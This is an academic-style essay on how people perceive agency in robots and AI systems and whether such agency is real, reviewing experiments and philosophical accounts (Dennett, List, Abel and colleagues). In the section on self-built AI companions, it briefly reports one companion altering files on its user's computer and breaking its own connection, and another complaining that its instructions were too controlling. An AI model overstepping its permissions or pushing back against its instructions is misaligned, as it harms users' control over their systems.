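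Banks's questionnaire on perceived moral agency has a different drawback for studying the effect of technical knowledge. According to the HRI Scale Database, its dependency dimension represents an absence of agency, so a participant who agrees that a robot relies on its programming counts as perceiving less agency in it. A programmer who agrees may only be reporting a fact about the robot, and may still feel that it has a will of its own. Knowing about the program can therefore lower measured agency on this dimension without changing how much agency the programmer perceives.

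Williams's laboratory has since begun work on a scale for autonomy alone, the Robot Autonomy Perception Scale, and *Toward RAPS* (2024) describes the first steps. The motivation is that people may think a robot with less actual autonomy is less intelligent, and then trust it less. Here "perceived" refers to what people believe, whereas in the 2021 theory it referred to the agency a robot has at the user's level.

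The InStance Test measures whether people take what Dennett calls the intentional stance, predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and goals, or the design stance, predicting it from how its designers meant it to behave. The test has 34 short picture stories about a humanoid robot called iCub (Roselli, Navare and Wykowska, 2024). Below each story is a scale from 0 to 100, with a mechanical explanation at one end, such as calibration or a malfunction, and a mental one at the other, such as curiosity or desire. The test is good at showing which kind of explanation comes more naturally to someone, but less good at showing what they believe, because a learning robot may fit neither end of the scale. The mug robot, for example, changed cupboards without being miscalibrated or needing to desire anything.

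Research on virtual reality almost reverses this vocabulary, calling a computer-controlled figure an "agent" and a person-controlled one an "avatar". *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) follows the field's usual definition of perceived agency as the extent to which someone takes a virtual figure to represent a real person in real time. Someone who thinks a figure is a wilful and independent computer program should therefore give it the lowest possible score.

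### Timing, gaze and brain waves

People also adjust their answers to what seems sensible, so most adults are reluctant to tell a researcher that a robot vacuum cleaner has wishes. Some researchers therefore measure responses that are harder to control.

When people do something deliberately, they tend to judge the action and its result to be closer together in time than they were. *Observed non-humanoid Robot Actions Induce Vicarious Agency When Perceived as Social Actors* reports a similar effect in people who watched a robot act after playing a social game with it, but not in people who had handled it as a purely mechanical object. Participants are unlikely to fake this result, because they are asked about time, not agency. But the result shows how observers connect a robot's action with what follows, and they could connect the two closely without thinking that the robot has goals.

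Where people look is another possible measure, though it can be unreliable. Zhang and colleagues tracked participants' eyes and heads and found no significant differences between conditions that they rated very differently on questionnaires. In about a quarter of the recordings, the headset registered no time spent looking at the virtual figure, and in some the tracking had clearly failed.

Cosmos' *Showing what we think about robots* describes an experiment in which researchers at the Italian Institute of Technology recorded the brain waves of 52 volunteers at rest and later asked them to interpret a robot's actions. According to IIT OpenTalk's *What is your attitude towards a humanoid robot*, the researchers could predict from these recordings who would lean towards intentional explanations and who towards mechanical ones. Since the brain activity came before the robot's actions, it can't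 have been a reaction to them. It reflects a difference between people that they bring to any robot.

### What sets the impression off

People can see agents in very simple movement. In a film that Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made in the 1940s, triangles and a circle move around a plain background, and viewers describe a story of pursuit, conflict and escape. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) relates such findings to an evolutionary explanation by Justin Barrett. An animal that mistakes a predator for a bush moving in the wind may be killed, whereas the opposite mistake does it little harm. If this explanation is right, we should expect people to detect too many agents rather than too few.

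Movement alone is not always enough, however. *Perspectives on agency* (Takayama, 2011) describes experiments in which the psychologist Susan Johnson used a fuzzy blob the size of a beach ball that could move, beep and flash lights. Infants and adults followed the blob's "gaze", turning to look where it had turned, when it responded to another person but not when it merely moved by itself. In Floridi and Sanders's terms, visible interactivity mattered here as well as apparent autonomy.

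People interpret detailed cues less consistently. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 24 people explained why they thought a person or a computer was controlling a virtual woman. All 24 mentioned how she moved, but 11 took small movements as a sign of a human controller and four took them as a sign of a computer. Her greeting wave convinced ten participants that she was human and five that she was not. One participant found her movements "too smooth", and another thought her gestures matched her words too well. Thirteen attributed an unexplained pause before an answer to a computer processing the question, but 19 thought a human was in control if she looked away or said "umm" while thinking.

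Surprising behaviour makes people look for a motive, but it does not necessarily make them see the agent as more independent. Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues (*People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents*, 2025) asked 855 Americans to imagine buying a used car from a man called Tim or a robot called Salesbot. The seller took either 5% or 85% off the price, and gave no reason for the larger discount. On a seven-point scale, the larger discount raised agreement that the seller had a hidden agenda by 1.3 points for Tim and 0.6 for Salesbot. But participants rated sellers who offered it as slightly less autonomous than those who offered the smaller one (4.50 against 4.75). The larger discount also made them more suspicious of the dealership's manager, so they attributed at least some of the suspected motive to someone other than the seller.

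Fluent language is probably the strongest cue today. Users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, credited it with understanding and empathy, and researchers call this the ELIZA effect. Freire and colleagues propose calling the modern version "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They think it may occur even when people know they are talking to a computer.

### In the moment and on reflection

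Takayama describes this gap between what people know and how they respond by distinguishing in-the-moment perception from reflective perception. The first is how something seems to a person who is dealing with it, and the second is what the same person thinks after stepping back. The adults Johnson studied followed the blob's gaze even though they denied that it was a true agent.

Takayama's best example is a photograph of a robot called PR2 handing a bottle of beer to a man named Jon. Jon helped write the code that lets PR2 deliver drinks by itself, but Takayama says PR2 can still feel very much like an agent at the moment it hands over the bottle. This is an anecdote, and nobody measured Jon's impression. But it shows that Takayama's distinction is different from the one between a user and a developer, because Jon always has a developer's information but isn't always using it. Michie chose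 to leave out the beads when he described MENACE by its moves, whereas Jon presumably doesn't choose to find PR2 agentic.

An expert surgeon may also experience a remotely controlled instrument as part of his own body, while believing on reflection that it is just another machine in the hospital. NEO's operators may have a similar experience. If so, the robot's arms could feel like the operator's own while looking to a guest like the arms of a separate agent.

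Not everyone has such impressions, even of the same product. Some Roomba owners name their vacuum cleaners and worry about them choking on things, but in one study that Takayama cites, seven of 14 owners formed no social relationship with the machine.

Most surveys record reflective perceptions. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) showed 975 Americans pictures and two-sentence descriptions of AI systems, animals, people and objects. Each participant rated 13 of the 26 entities from 0 to 100 on their ability to plan, work towards goals and control themselves. The averages for the 14 AI systems ranged from 22 for Jennie, a robot puppy, to 39 for Cicero, a program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy. A rock averaged 4 and an adult human 94, and an ant scored higher than any of the AI systems.

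Jennie came last of the AI systems for agency but first for experience, meaning the ability to feel pleasure and pain, although its score there was still only 17. Participants seem to have taken its lifelike body as a sign of feelings more than of plans. They also had only a short text about each system, which for Cicero mentioned its ability to negotiate and deceive. Reading about a system may produce a weaker impression than using it. Ladak and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people gave ChatGPT higher ratings for both agency and experience after seeing its replies to just three prompts.

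### People who built their own companions

If technical knowledge removed the impression of agency, people who had configured an AI system themselves should be among the least likely to see it as an agent. For *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions using general-purpose language models. They had added features such as long-term memory, tools and timers that start the model when nobody has written to it. Nine described the companion as a romantic partner and one as a friend and assistant. The relationships had lasted from three months to two years, and six of the women had never programmed before.

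The participants understood what they had built, but still experienced it as someone independent of them. P1 said she knew that AI has no consciousness, yet her companion felt more like a being with a soul. P2 wanted an AI partner to have an independent personality "even though that personality may be simulated".

P10 explained her view most precisely. She had mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a certain school. Later, after a timer woke her companion, it looked up the school's website without being asked, and she was very moved. The interviewers asked whether it mattered that a program had triggered this. She said it didn't, because although "waking him up was programmed", the companion had decided at that moment what to do.

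An engineer who read P10's settings would agree with her that the timer explains why her companion acted then, but not why it looked up that school. She also claims that the companion wanted to know more about the school, or cared about her, and nothing about the timer supports that. Feng and colleagues conclude that people perceive autonomy where the configuration leaves a choice to the model. So P10 didn't know how the model made the choice she attributed to her companion. She was like a visitor who knows from MENACE's manual when the operator will shake a box, but has never seen the beads. We therefore can't tell from the interviews what she would think if she also knew how the model came to choose the school.

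The same paper shows how easily a user can mistake a default for a choice. Feng and colleagues also read the code of 12 open-source projects, though not the ones their interviewees used. One of them, pulse, wakes the model and lets it choose whether to explore, create, contact the user or rest. In another, dylan-heartbeat, the model has to write a special marker to stay silent, and the program sends anything else to the user's phone. A user who gets a message from dylan-heartbeat might think the companion decided to write, when the model only left out the marker. The program also keeps a diary of the times the model stayed silent, but the researchers found no code that lets the model read it. The entries could make the companion seem to have a life of its own without affecting anything it later says.

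Several participants changed the system by acting on their impressions. P3 deleted many of her companion's instructions after it output a complaint that they were too controlling. P10 went to great trouble to connect an email account so that her companion could write to pen pals without her reading the letters. But seeing the companion as a partner did not stop people from treating it as software when it malfunctioned. When P1's companion altered files on her computer and broke its own connection, she removed its permission to edit anything.

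The study shows that people can have this kind of knowledge and still have a strong impression of agency. It can't show how often this happens, because the researchers looked for people who had kept up a relationship with a companion they had built. Anyone who configured a companion, didn't see it as an agent and lost interest would not have been interviewed.

### Being told who is in control

Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler kind of knowledge. Each of their 24 participants wore a headset and interviewed four virtual women, asking them all the same five questions. Before each interview, an experimenter said whether a person or a computer was in control. This was true at the start, but in two of the four interviews control switched after the second answer, without warning and in less than half a second. After each interview, participants rated how much the woman had seemed to be under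 human control and how much they liked her. The table gives the median ratings, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Told at the start | Answers 1 and 2 | Answers 3 to 5 | Human control | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | Recording | Recording | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Computer | Recording | Live person | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Person | Live person | Recording | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| Person | Live person | Live person | 6.2 | 6.0 |

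The ratings of human control depended mostly on how the interview began. Participants gave the third woman a significantly higher score than the second, although the third had spent less time under a person's control. When two interviews began the same way, a later switch made no significant difference to the score. Liking followed the women's behaviour more closely. Participants liked the second woman significantly more than the first, and the fourth more than the third. They seem to have noticed something about the live performance without concluding that a person had taken over or left.

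In a second phase, participants learned that control might have changed, watched recordings of their interviews and moved a slider between "Real Human" and "Computer Program". Their ratings still did not change significantly after either kind of switch. One participant admitted moving the slider towards the computer end only because of what the experimenter had said. Another had looked for faults in the lip movements after being told that a computer was in control.

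The study can't separate the effect of being told from that of a first impression, because what participants were told always matched what they first saw. The "computer" was also a recording of the same woman who performed live, which made the two unusually hard to tell apart. With only 24 participants, the lack of a significant change is weak evidence that nothing changed, especially since both differences were in the direction expected if people had partly noticed the switch. Still, the result suggests a risk for products such as NEO, where an operator may take over halfway through a chore. What users are told at the start of a session may keep shaping what they believe after it stops being true, so a signal that changes at the moment of the switch, like NEO's ear lights, is better.

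Earlier experiments on disclosure have had mixed results. In one by von der Pütten and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, telling people who controlled a virtual figure had no detectable effect on how they judged it or behaved towards it, while realistic behaviour affected both. A later meta-analysis found that people felt more strongly that they were in someone's company, and judged a figure more favourably, when they believed a person controlled it, but it found no effect on behaviour.

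Lebrun and colleagues described control differently, telling some participants that the seller thought independently and set the prices, and others that the seller had limited competence and had to negotiate each price with the manager. The first description raised perceived autonomy from 3.81 to 5.44 out of seven. The man and the robot differed much less, scoring 4.92 and 4.34 with equivalent descriptions. The descriptions varied competence along with control, so we can't tell which one people responded to. Participants also rated the autonomous sellers as more self-interested, but they rated Salesbot far lower than Tim on self-interest overall (2.77 against 5.28), which suggests that people can accept that a robot makes its own decisions without thinking that it makes them for its own sake.

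### Roboticists, therapists and students

Professional training gives people more thorough knowledge than a sentence from an experimenter. After exclusions, Roselli and colleagues compared 15 people who had or were taking a doctorate in robotics with 16 psychotherapists who had a similar number of years of education. The therapists gave more intentional explanations on the InStance Test, and their resting brain activity was stronger in the gamma range, which earlier work had associated with thinking about other minds.

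This difference could mean that knowing how robots work weakens the impression of agency, or that the therapists' training raised their scores, since they spend their working lives explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires. Roselli and colleagues favour the second explanation. Separating the two would require a third group trained in neither field. The groups also differed in sex and age. All 16 therapists were women, 11 of the 15 roboticists were men, and the therapists were about six years older on average. The researchers ran extra analyses to check for effects of age and sex, but samples this small make it hard to separate those effects from the effect of profession.

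In one study, teaching people how robots work made them more likely to see a robot as an agent. In Italy, 134 students aged 18 and 19 took half of the InStance Test before a 45-minute lecture on how robots work and the other half afterwards. The lecture ended with two videos of the same scene, in which a person watches films with iCub. The first showed what the person saw, and the second showed an experimenter in another room controlling the robot's speech and movements. The researchers expected this to make iCub look like a machine without a will of its own. Instead, the average score rose from about 35 to about 42, both for students of art and for those at scientific and technical schools. Among the 37 students at technical schools alone, it rose from 40 to 54.

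The researchers suggest that people warm to things as they become familiar with them. The second video may also have given students a reason to explain iCub's behaviour in mental terms, since it showed that a human mind was behind that behaviour. But the rise may not come from the lecture, because no group took both halves of the test without it, and the stories in the second half may have prompted more intentional answers. I would not conclude that lectures on robotics make people see more agents, but the result counts against the simple idea that explaining how a robot works removes the impression of agency.

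### Which knowledge, and which impression?

These results conflict less once we consider what each group knew. Zhang and colleagues' participants knew who was in control at the start. The students had seen that a person could operate iCub. The roboticists knew how robots work in general, and P10 knew when her companion would wake up. But none of them had the equivalent of a running count of MENACE's beads, and none could have predicted what the machine would do next. If people see agency in a machine partly because they can't fully explain its behavior, all of these people still had that reason to see it.

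The studies also measured different impressions. Zhang and colleagues measured people's belief that a person was in control, which should fall when they are told that a computer is. P10 never believed that there was a person behind her companion, so this kind of disclosure had nothing to correct. She had the impression that the program itself was someone. Feng and colleagues make a similar point about a Californian law on companion chatbots. The law focuses largely on making sure that users know they are talking to an AI, which the participants in their study already knew.

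Current evidence suggests that telling people how a machine is controlled can change what they say about it, sometimes by a lot. There is much less evidence that it changes how the machine seems to them while they are dealing with it. To test this better, researchers could give the mug robot to several hundred households and choose at random which of them also receive the programmer's two instructions and a live display of the cupboard scores. They could then compare people's quick responses during use with their considered answers a week later. If Takayama is right, the display should affect the considered answers more than the quick responses.

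### What an impression is evidence of

Even a perfect version of this experiment would not show whether the mug robot is an agent. In the timing study, people who had played a game with the robot and people who had handled it as an object saw the same machine, so the difference between the groups came from their experience with it. Similarly, naming a Roomba does not make it more capable. An impression that survives a full explanation can still be wrong, just as two equal lines in a visual illusion can still look unequal after someone has measured them.

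Psychologists' explanations of why people see an agent don't show that there isn't one, either. Barrett's account predicts that bushes will often startle an animal, but sometimes a bush really does hide a predator. The roboticists' lower scores don't make iCub any less of an agent, just as Michie didn't make MENACE learn any less by counting its beads. Freire and colleagues distinguish what an AI system can do from why people attribute abilities to it. They also warn that better performance in conversation could simply strengthen the ELIZA effect.

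An impression is good evidence of a feature only if it tends to change when the feature does. Zhang and colleagues tested this for human control and found that participants' ratings did not reliably change with it. A similar test for adaptability could compare the mug robot that learns with the one that has a timer set for Thursday. Only the first has learned where the mugs go, but the owners see both robots behave identically all week, so they would have no reason to rate them differently on any of these scales.

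## Is agency relative to the observer, or real at a higher level?

We cannot tell from people's impressions whether the mug robot is an agent, since a robot with a timer would have made the same impression all week. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what does settle the question. Some think the answer always depends on choices someone makes before examining the robot. Others think agency is a real feature of some systems but appears only in descriptions coarser than the code. Still others think the way a machine works can show that it is not an agent, however it behaves.

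### Four choices before there is an answer

Abel and colleagues take agency to be a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. Following Barandiaran and colleagues' 2009 account, they divide it into four conditions: the system has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, it is the source of its own actions, it has a goal, and it adapts its actions in light of that goal. They argue that checking each condition requires first making a choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

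In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick in a person's hand may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. The same problem arises in software. One could draw the agent's boundary around a whole learning program, including its random-number generator, or only around the last few layers of its neural network and treat everything else as the environment. Some standard quantities, such as the program's best policy, can change with the boundary.

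The source of an action also depends on what one includes. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the wall's movement comes from the ball and its operator, whereas a bird flapping its wings seems to move itself. Researchers use causal models to make such judgements precise, but the result depends on which variables they include. If a model of SnackBot's conversations leaves out the operator's clicks, the robot will count as the source of its remarks.

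Goals are the hardest of the four to pin down. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could be said to have the goal of doing so. A rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing all observers that it is a rock. Abel and colleagues support the point with a result from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer from a system's behaviour what reward it is pursuing. If the reward is always zero, every behaviour earns the highest possible reward, so this reward fits any behaviour. To rule it out, researchers need a further principle, such as a preference for some kinds of goal over others. The mug robot's behaviour over the week similarly fits both the goal of putting mugs where the owner wants them and the goal of avoiding corrections.

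The fourth choice, which changes count as adaptation, is the one Zadeh identified in 1963.

The conclusion that *any* measurement of agency needs a frame is stronger than the steps leading to it. Abel and colleagues say that "nearly all" agents have several plausible boundaries, and that in some cases the choice of causal variables changes whether a system counts as an agent. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof for later. They also examine the conditions one at a time, which leaves open how freely one may combine the choices. With complete freedom, even the rock could qualify as an agent if one drew the boundary around it, left the slope out of the causal model, gave it the goal of rolling downhill and counted every change of speed as adaptation.

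They want to avoid this result, so they look for a principle that would exclude goals like the rock's, which they call meaningless. But they admit it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and suggest comparing frames by how well each one predicts or explains. Without such a principle, their view can explain why people disagree about the rock and the thermostat, but it can't determine who is right.

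### Does needing a choice make the answer arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues themselves call the choices arbitrary. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object, in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, that the view makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". Agency could then not be an objective feature of anything.

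The comparison with physics, where the term "reference frame" comes from, suggests that this conclusion is hasty. A passenger asleep on a train moves at 0 km/h relative to the seat and at 100 km/h relative to the track. Somebody has to choose the seat or the track as the reference, but after that the speed depends on the train, not on where the observer is. A person on the platform can work out the passenger's speed relative to the seat, just as Michie could describe MENACE without mentioning the beads.

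Physicists have rules for converting a speed from one frame to another. In everyday mechanics, they also have quantities that stay the same in every frame, such as the difference between two passengers' speeds. Abel and colleagues offer no equivalent of either for agency, so it is hard to stop somebody from choosing a frame to get the verdict they want.

Comparing systems within the same frame partly solves this problem. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) makes agenthood relative to several explicit choices, including what counts as outside the system, which features to treat as objects and how far ahead to look. It denies that this is "an arbitrary observer effect", because its claims compare systems for which all these choices are the same. Suppose we compare the mug robot with a factory arm that repeats one movement. We draw the boundary around each machine and its computer, correct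 both for a week, and record any resulting change in where they put things. Anyone who makes this comparison will find that only the mug robot changes. We would see no difference if we watched for only a second, but no choice of duration would make the arm the more adaptable machine.

Kagan and colleagues prefer to look for an objective requirement for agency in how a system processes information. They define three classes of system. A Class I system reacts to its present input and has no memory. A Class II system has internal states, so past inputs affect its responses, but it always combines inputs and states in the same way. In a Class III system, the system's own activity changes how it combines inputs and states. They propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III is not enough.

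This proposal needs a frame too. MENACE is in Class III if the beads are part of how it combines information, and in Class II if they are an internal state that a fixed manual operates on. Kagan and colleagues give "classical on/off thermostats" as examples of Class I, but they put "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II. This may be because many such devices switch on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one, so between the two they have to store whether they are on. But then the class depends on whether the description includes that memory. Their hierarchy is a useful frame, stated much more exactly than most, and its results are objective in the same sense as a speed relative to the track.

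They are more convincing when they warn against judging agency from behaviour alone. Agency is a capacity, so what a system would have done in other conditions matters. The best poker player at the table can lose all evening because of bad cards. Likewise, a robot that nobody ever corrects may still be able to learn.

### Patterns that exist before anyone finds them

If we choose the frame by how well it predicts and explains, we need to know whether a good prediction tells us anything about the system or only about the person making it. Dennett spent much of his career on this question. We take what he calls the intentional stance when we predict a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals to it. For example, we expect the lodger to put her mug by the kettle because she knows that the owner wants it there and would like to avoid an argument. If we took his physical stance instead,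 we would have to predict the same action from her physical make-up and the laws of physics.

For Dennett, any system whose behaviour is "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is an intentional system. This seems to make agency depend on the observer, but Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that a pattern can be real even if we have to look in a particular way to notice it.

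His illustration uses six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program printed all of them, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones to make five black bars, but it added random errors, more to some pictures than to others. Sending the colour of every dot takes 900 bits, one per dot. If a picture has few errors, it is much shorter to send "ten black, ten white, and so on, with the following exceptions". Each exception is a number up to 900, which takes ten bits, so nine wrong dots take 90 bits, plus a few for the bars. If 90 dots are wrong, this method takes at least 900 bits and saves nothing, although a cleverer code could still save some. In the noisiest picture, the errors have destroyed the pattern completely.

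Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Creatures with other senses might notice patterns that people miss, and those patterns would have been there all along. But he still ties patterns to observers, because he thinks a pattern nobody could recognise even in principle is a contradiction. He calls his position mild realism. It lies between the view that beliefs are definite structures in the brain and the view that they exist only for an interpreter.

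Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. Nobody can touch a centre of gravity, but it helps us describe real forces. By contrast, the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he ever lost is just as well defined but useless.

To apply the test to the mug robot, suppose it puts away 1,000 mugs in a year, while the owner changes their mind four times and the robot eventually follows each time. Recording which cupboard each mug went into takes 1,000 bits. Listing the four mugs at which the robot switched cupboards takes only 40, plus a few for the starting cupboard. The pattern is therefore real, and as real for the programmer as for the owner, because reading the code does not make the record harder to shorten.

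This supports the owner's view less than it might seem to. A year of the factory arm's behavior can be described in even fewer bits, and nobody would call the arm more of an agent for that reason. The short description of the mug robot only lists when the cupboards changed, so it isn't specifically about beliefs and goals. A description in terms of goals is evidence of agency, and not just of order, only if it does better than other short descriptions as well as a complete record.

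### One coarse state, three possible weeks

Describing a robot as making choices may be useful but still seem false if its code allows only one outcome. The philosopher Christian List addresses the same problem in people, where it is an old argument against free will. According to this argument, an action is free only if the agent could have done otherwise, but in a deterministic world the present state allows only one future, so nobody can ever do otherwise.

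List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, keeps the first premise and rejects the second. Many philosophers who think free will is compatible with determinism interpret "could have done otherwise" as "would have done otherwise, if she had tried". List finds this too weak, because it might be true of someone whose obsession made trying impossible. He wants the alternative to be actually possible. He distinguishes physical possibility, which depends on the complete state of the world, from agential possibility, which depends only on the coarser state of the agent and the surroundings. More than one action can be possible in the agential sense even when only one is physically possible.

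List and Pivato (2015), in *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics and the philosophy of science*, define a history as the sequence of a system's states over time. They call the system deterministic if every history, up to any moment, has only one possible continuation, and indeterministic otherwise.

The mug robot can show how one machine meets both definitions. Suppose the factory ships each robot with five points split between two cupboards in one of three ways. Each robot follows the usual two instructions, and its owner corrects it whenever it uses the sink cupboard.

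| Starting scores (sink, kettle) | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0 | Sink | Sink | Sink | Kettle |
| 4, 1 | Sink | Sink | Kettle | Kettle |
| 3, 2 | Sink | Kettle | Kettle | Kettle |

At the fine level, which includes the scores, each starting point leads to only one possible sequence of events for the week. At the coarse level, the state includes only where the mug went and whether the owner moved it. On Monday evening, all three robots have the same coarse history, and two outcomes are possible for Tuesday. If the mug goes over the sink again on Tuesday, Wednesday also has two possible outcomes. Thursday always has only one, because all three robots use the kettle cupboard by then. The machine is therefore deterministic at the fine level and indeterministic at the coarse level, and both descriptions are correct.

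Two relations between the levels make this possible. The coarse state can't change unless the fine state does, which philosophers call supervenience. And several fine states can underlie the same coarse state, which *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, an exposition of List's view, calls multiple realizability.

An opponent will say that the robot's future seems open only because we don't know its exact starting state. If the factory makes equal numbers of the three versions, a third of the robots that used the sink on Monday will use the kettle cupboard on Tuesday. But our owner's robot started with 5 and 0, so it was never going to be one of them. It could have done otherwise only if its past had been different. *No Easy Compatibilism* reports that many philosophers are unwilling to deny that the past is fixed, and it counts List among several recent authors who claim to reconcile free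 will with determinism in a new way. List can answer that the past is the same in all three rows if we describe it at the coarse level, where the robot used the sink and the owner moved the mug. He can add that the opponent is combining a fine description of the past with a coarse description of the alternatives.

Not everyone accepts this separation. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, takes up List's challenge to show that determinism at the physical level makes it impossible to do otherwise at the agential level. He makes this connection with a probabilistic model, using assumptions to which he thinks List is committed. Galeazzi and Rendsvig, in *On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will*, accept that List's two-level model is consistent but argue that it is philosophically inadequate.

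The table supports the claim of consistency, but it also shows that openness at a coarse level is not enough for choice. A lamp with a loose wire has this openness too, because it may or may not light when the switch is down, and only the wire's exact position determines which. Nobody thinks the lamp has a choice. List therefore needs a reason to treat the coarse level as the right one for only some systems, and his reason is that our best explanations of those systems' behavior refer to agents and choices.

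### When a machine deserves the higher description

*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) applies this reasoning to machines. In List's sense, a system has free will if it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires, it has alternative possibilities to choose from, and those beliefs and desires control what it does. List argues that we should decide whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether there are good explanatory reasons to view it that way. A system can have free will even if its algorithms are deterministic and its behaviour is predictable. For example, List's friends can always predict that he will order a drink without alcohol, but he still chooses it.

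List treats being explicable as an agent only as evidence of agency, whereas Dennett treats it as what makes something an agent. In the same way, the success of explanations that use gravity is evidence that gravity exists. List compares explicability to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but is not the ability itself. Agency can therefore be a real capacity of a system even if nobody has explained the system correctly.

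His third condition, causal control, gives the higher level a causal role in addition to leaving the future open. A state makes the difference to an action if the action would not happen without the state, and would still happen in similar circumstances with it. On Thursday, for example, the mug robot's scores are 2 for the sink and 3 for the kettle. The robot used the kettle cupboard because the kettle had the higher score. Otherwise, the mug would have gone over the sink. The exact scores are too specific to be the cause, since the robot would have done the same with 1 and 4 or with 0 and 5. The coarser fact that the kettle scored higher covers all three cases, so even someone who can read every score has a good reason to mention it.

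But List would probably not call this robot an agent. He discusses a chess computer that rates every legal move and plays the best one, and a thermostat that "believes" the room is too cold. We can describe both as choosing between options, but a mechanical explanation works equally well and may be simpler. He therefore attributes choice only where doing so is "explanatorily clearly superior". The mug robot's two instructions explain its behaviour briefly and completely, so beliefs and desires would add nothing.

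The version with a language model is different. An engineer could in principle explain why it put a mug by the kettle by going through every multiplication in the network, but it is more informative to say that the owner asked for this and the robot is trying to do what the owner asks. List thinks that more and more AI systems warrant such explanations, though he does not try to settle whether any current one has free will. He takes seriously the objection that a language model may answer the same question differently for different users, which would count against its having stable beliefs. Like Levinstein and Herrmann, whom he cites, he regards this as largely an empirical matter. He is not worried that many systems wait for a prompt, since they may be agents only while working on a task, just as a hibernating animal's agency is temporarily dormant.

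His criterion does have a weakness, which looks like the same problem as with MENACE. He says that attributing agency would be warranted for a system so complex that explanations without it are "practically infeasible", but whether an explanation is feasible depends on who is explaining. If researchers discovered a ten-line account of how the language model handles corrections, the robot would fail a test it had passed the day before, although nothing in it had changed.

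List has a better answer to this than Floridi and Sanders had. Since he treats explanation as evidence, he can say that the ten-line account would show that the robot had never been an agent, just as astronomers who trace a supposed planet to a flaw in the telescope conclude that the planet never existed. This answer keeps agency real, but it makes every attribution of agency to a poorly understood machine provisional. It also suggests that the proper test is whether a description in terms of goals is still clearly better for someone who already knows the mechanism. If it is, the description is supported by more than the system's complexity.

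### Mechanisms that count against agency

On some accounts, agency requires features that useful explanations alone can't establish. In *Introducing a four-fold way to conceptualize artificial agency*, van Lier (2023) notes that philosophers have connected agency with setting goals, mental causes of action, reasoning about what to do and the ability to settle what happens. Van Lier thinks almost nobody had been willing to attribute any of these to the AI systems of the time, but still defends calling some research systems agents because the word explains their active role better than "instrument" does. Van Lier treats the objections to this use as standards that a good concept of artificial agency should meet.

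*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) sets a high standard for agency, requiring an intention of one's own, an inner representation of the situation, an alternative outcome, a moment of conscious decision and ultimately responsibility. It argues that AI systems fail this standard because people set their "intentions" from outside and because the systems behave deterministically. The argument from determinism is weaker. Adding a random number to the mug robot's choice would remove the determinism without making the robot any more of an agent, and List's distinction between levels would leave room for alternatives even if the robot were deterministic. The argument from outside intentions is stronger, since the owner decides where the mugs belong and the manufacturer can alter the robot if it does something else. But people also get many goals from parents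 and employers. Agency presumably depends on whether they can examine those goals and give them up, which the mug robot certainly can't do.

A more technical objection is aimed at the idea that a coarse state can cause anything. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, write *x* for the low-level state of a system and *X* for a coarse state that depends entirely on it, so that *X* = *b*(*x*). In the mug robot, *x* could be the two scores and *X* the fact that the kettle's score is higher. Suppose the next low-level state depends on both:

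next *x* = *p*(*x*, *X*).

Since *X* is just *b*(*x*), we can replace it:

next *x* = *p*(*x*, *b*(*x*)).

The right-hand side now contains only *x*. Ohmura and colleagues conclude that *X* is an epiphenomenon, something that accompanies a process without affecting it. They add that a coarse state may improve predictions without causing anything, so predicting an action successfully from the intentional stance does not show what causes it.

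List would deny that the substitution proves this much. It shows that one can calculate the robot's next state without mentioning which score is higher, but the higher score is still what all the cases that end at the kettle have in common. For List, a cause is whatever makes a difference to the action. Ohmura and colleagues instead require that one could change the cause without directly changing the low-level state, and nobody can change which score is higher without changing a score. By their standard, the lodger's beliefs would not cause anything either if they merely depended on brain activity.

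Ohmura and colleagues therefore look for a system whose higher level has a law of its own. Their model contains low-level quantities, such as the connection strengths of two neural networks, and an equation that the networks should satisfy. For example, the result should be the same whichever network acts first. The connection strengths keep changing until the two sides of the equation match. A separate law then replaces the equation with another, and the adjustments begin again. The connection strengths do not determine which equation applies, so a change of equation can come first and cause a change below. Ohmura and colleagues assign the role of "I" to the law that selects the equations. They rank this above three simpler grades of agency: pursuing a goal, switching between goals and generating goals. They acknowledge that researchers differ over which grade should be called agency.

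The model shows that a known mechanism can count in favour of agency as well as against it, since they want a design that someone could build. But its independence depends partly on where they draw the line between the levels. A physical machine has to store the current equation somewhere, and if we include that storage in the low-level state, one fixed rule covers the whole machine, as F did for MENACE. The conditions also seem too easy to meet, since a heating system could meet them and few people would find an "I" in one. Such a system could keep a bedroom as warm as the living room by day and as warm as the hall by night, with an internal clock that switches between the two. The clock selects an equation by a law of its own, and the radiators reduce the mismatch.

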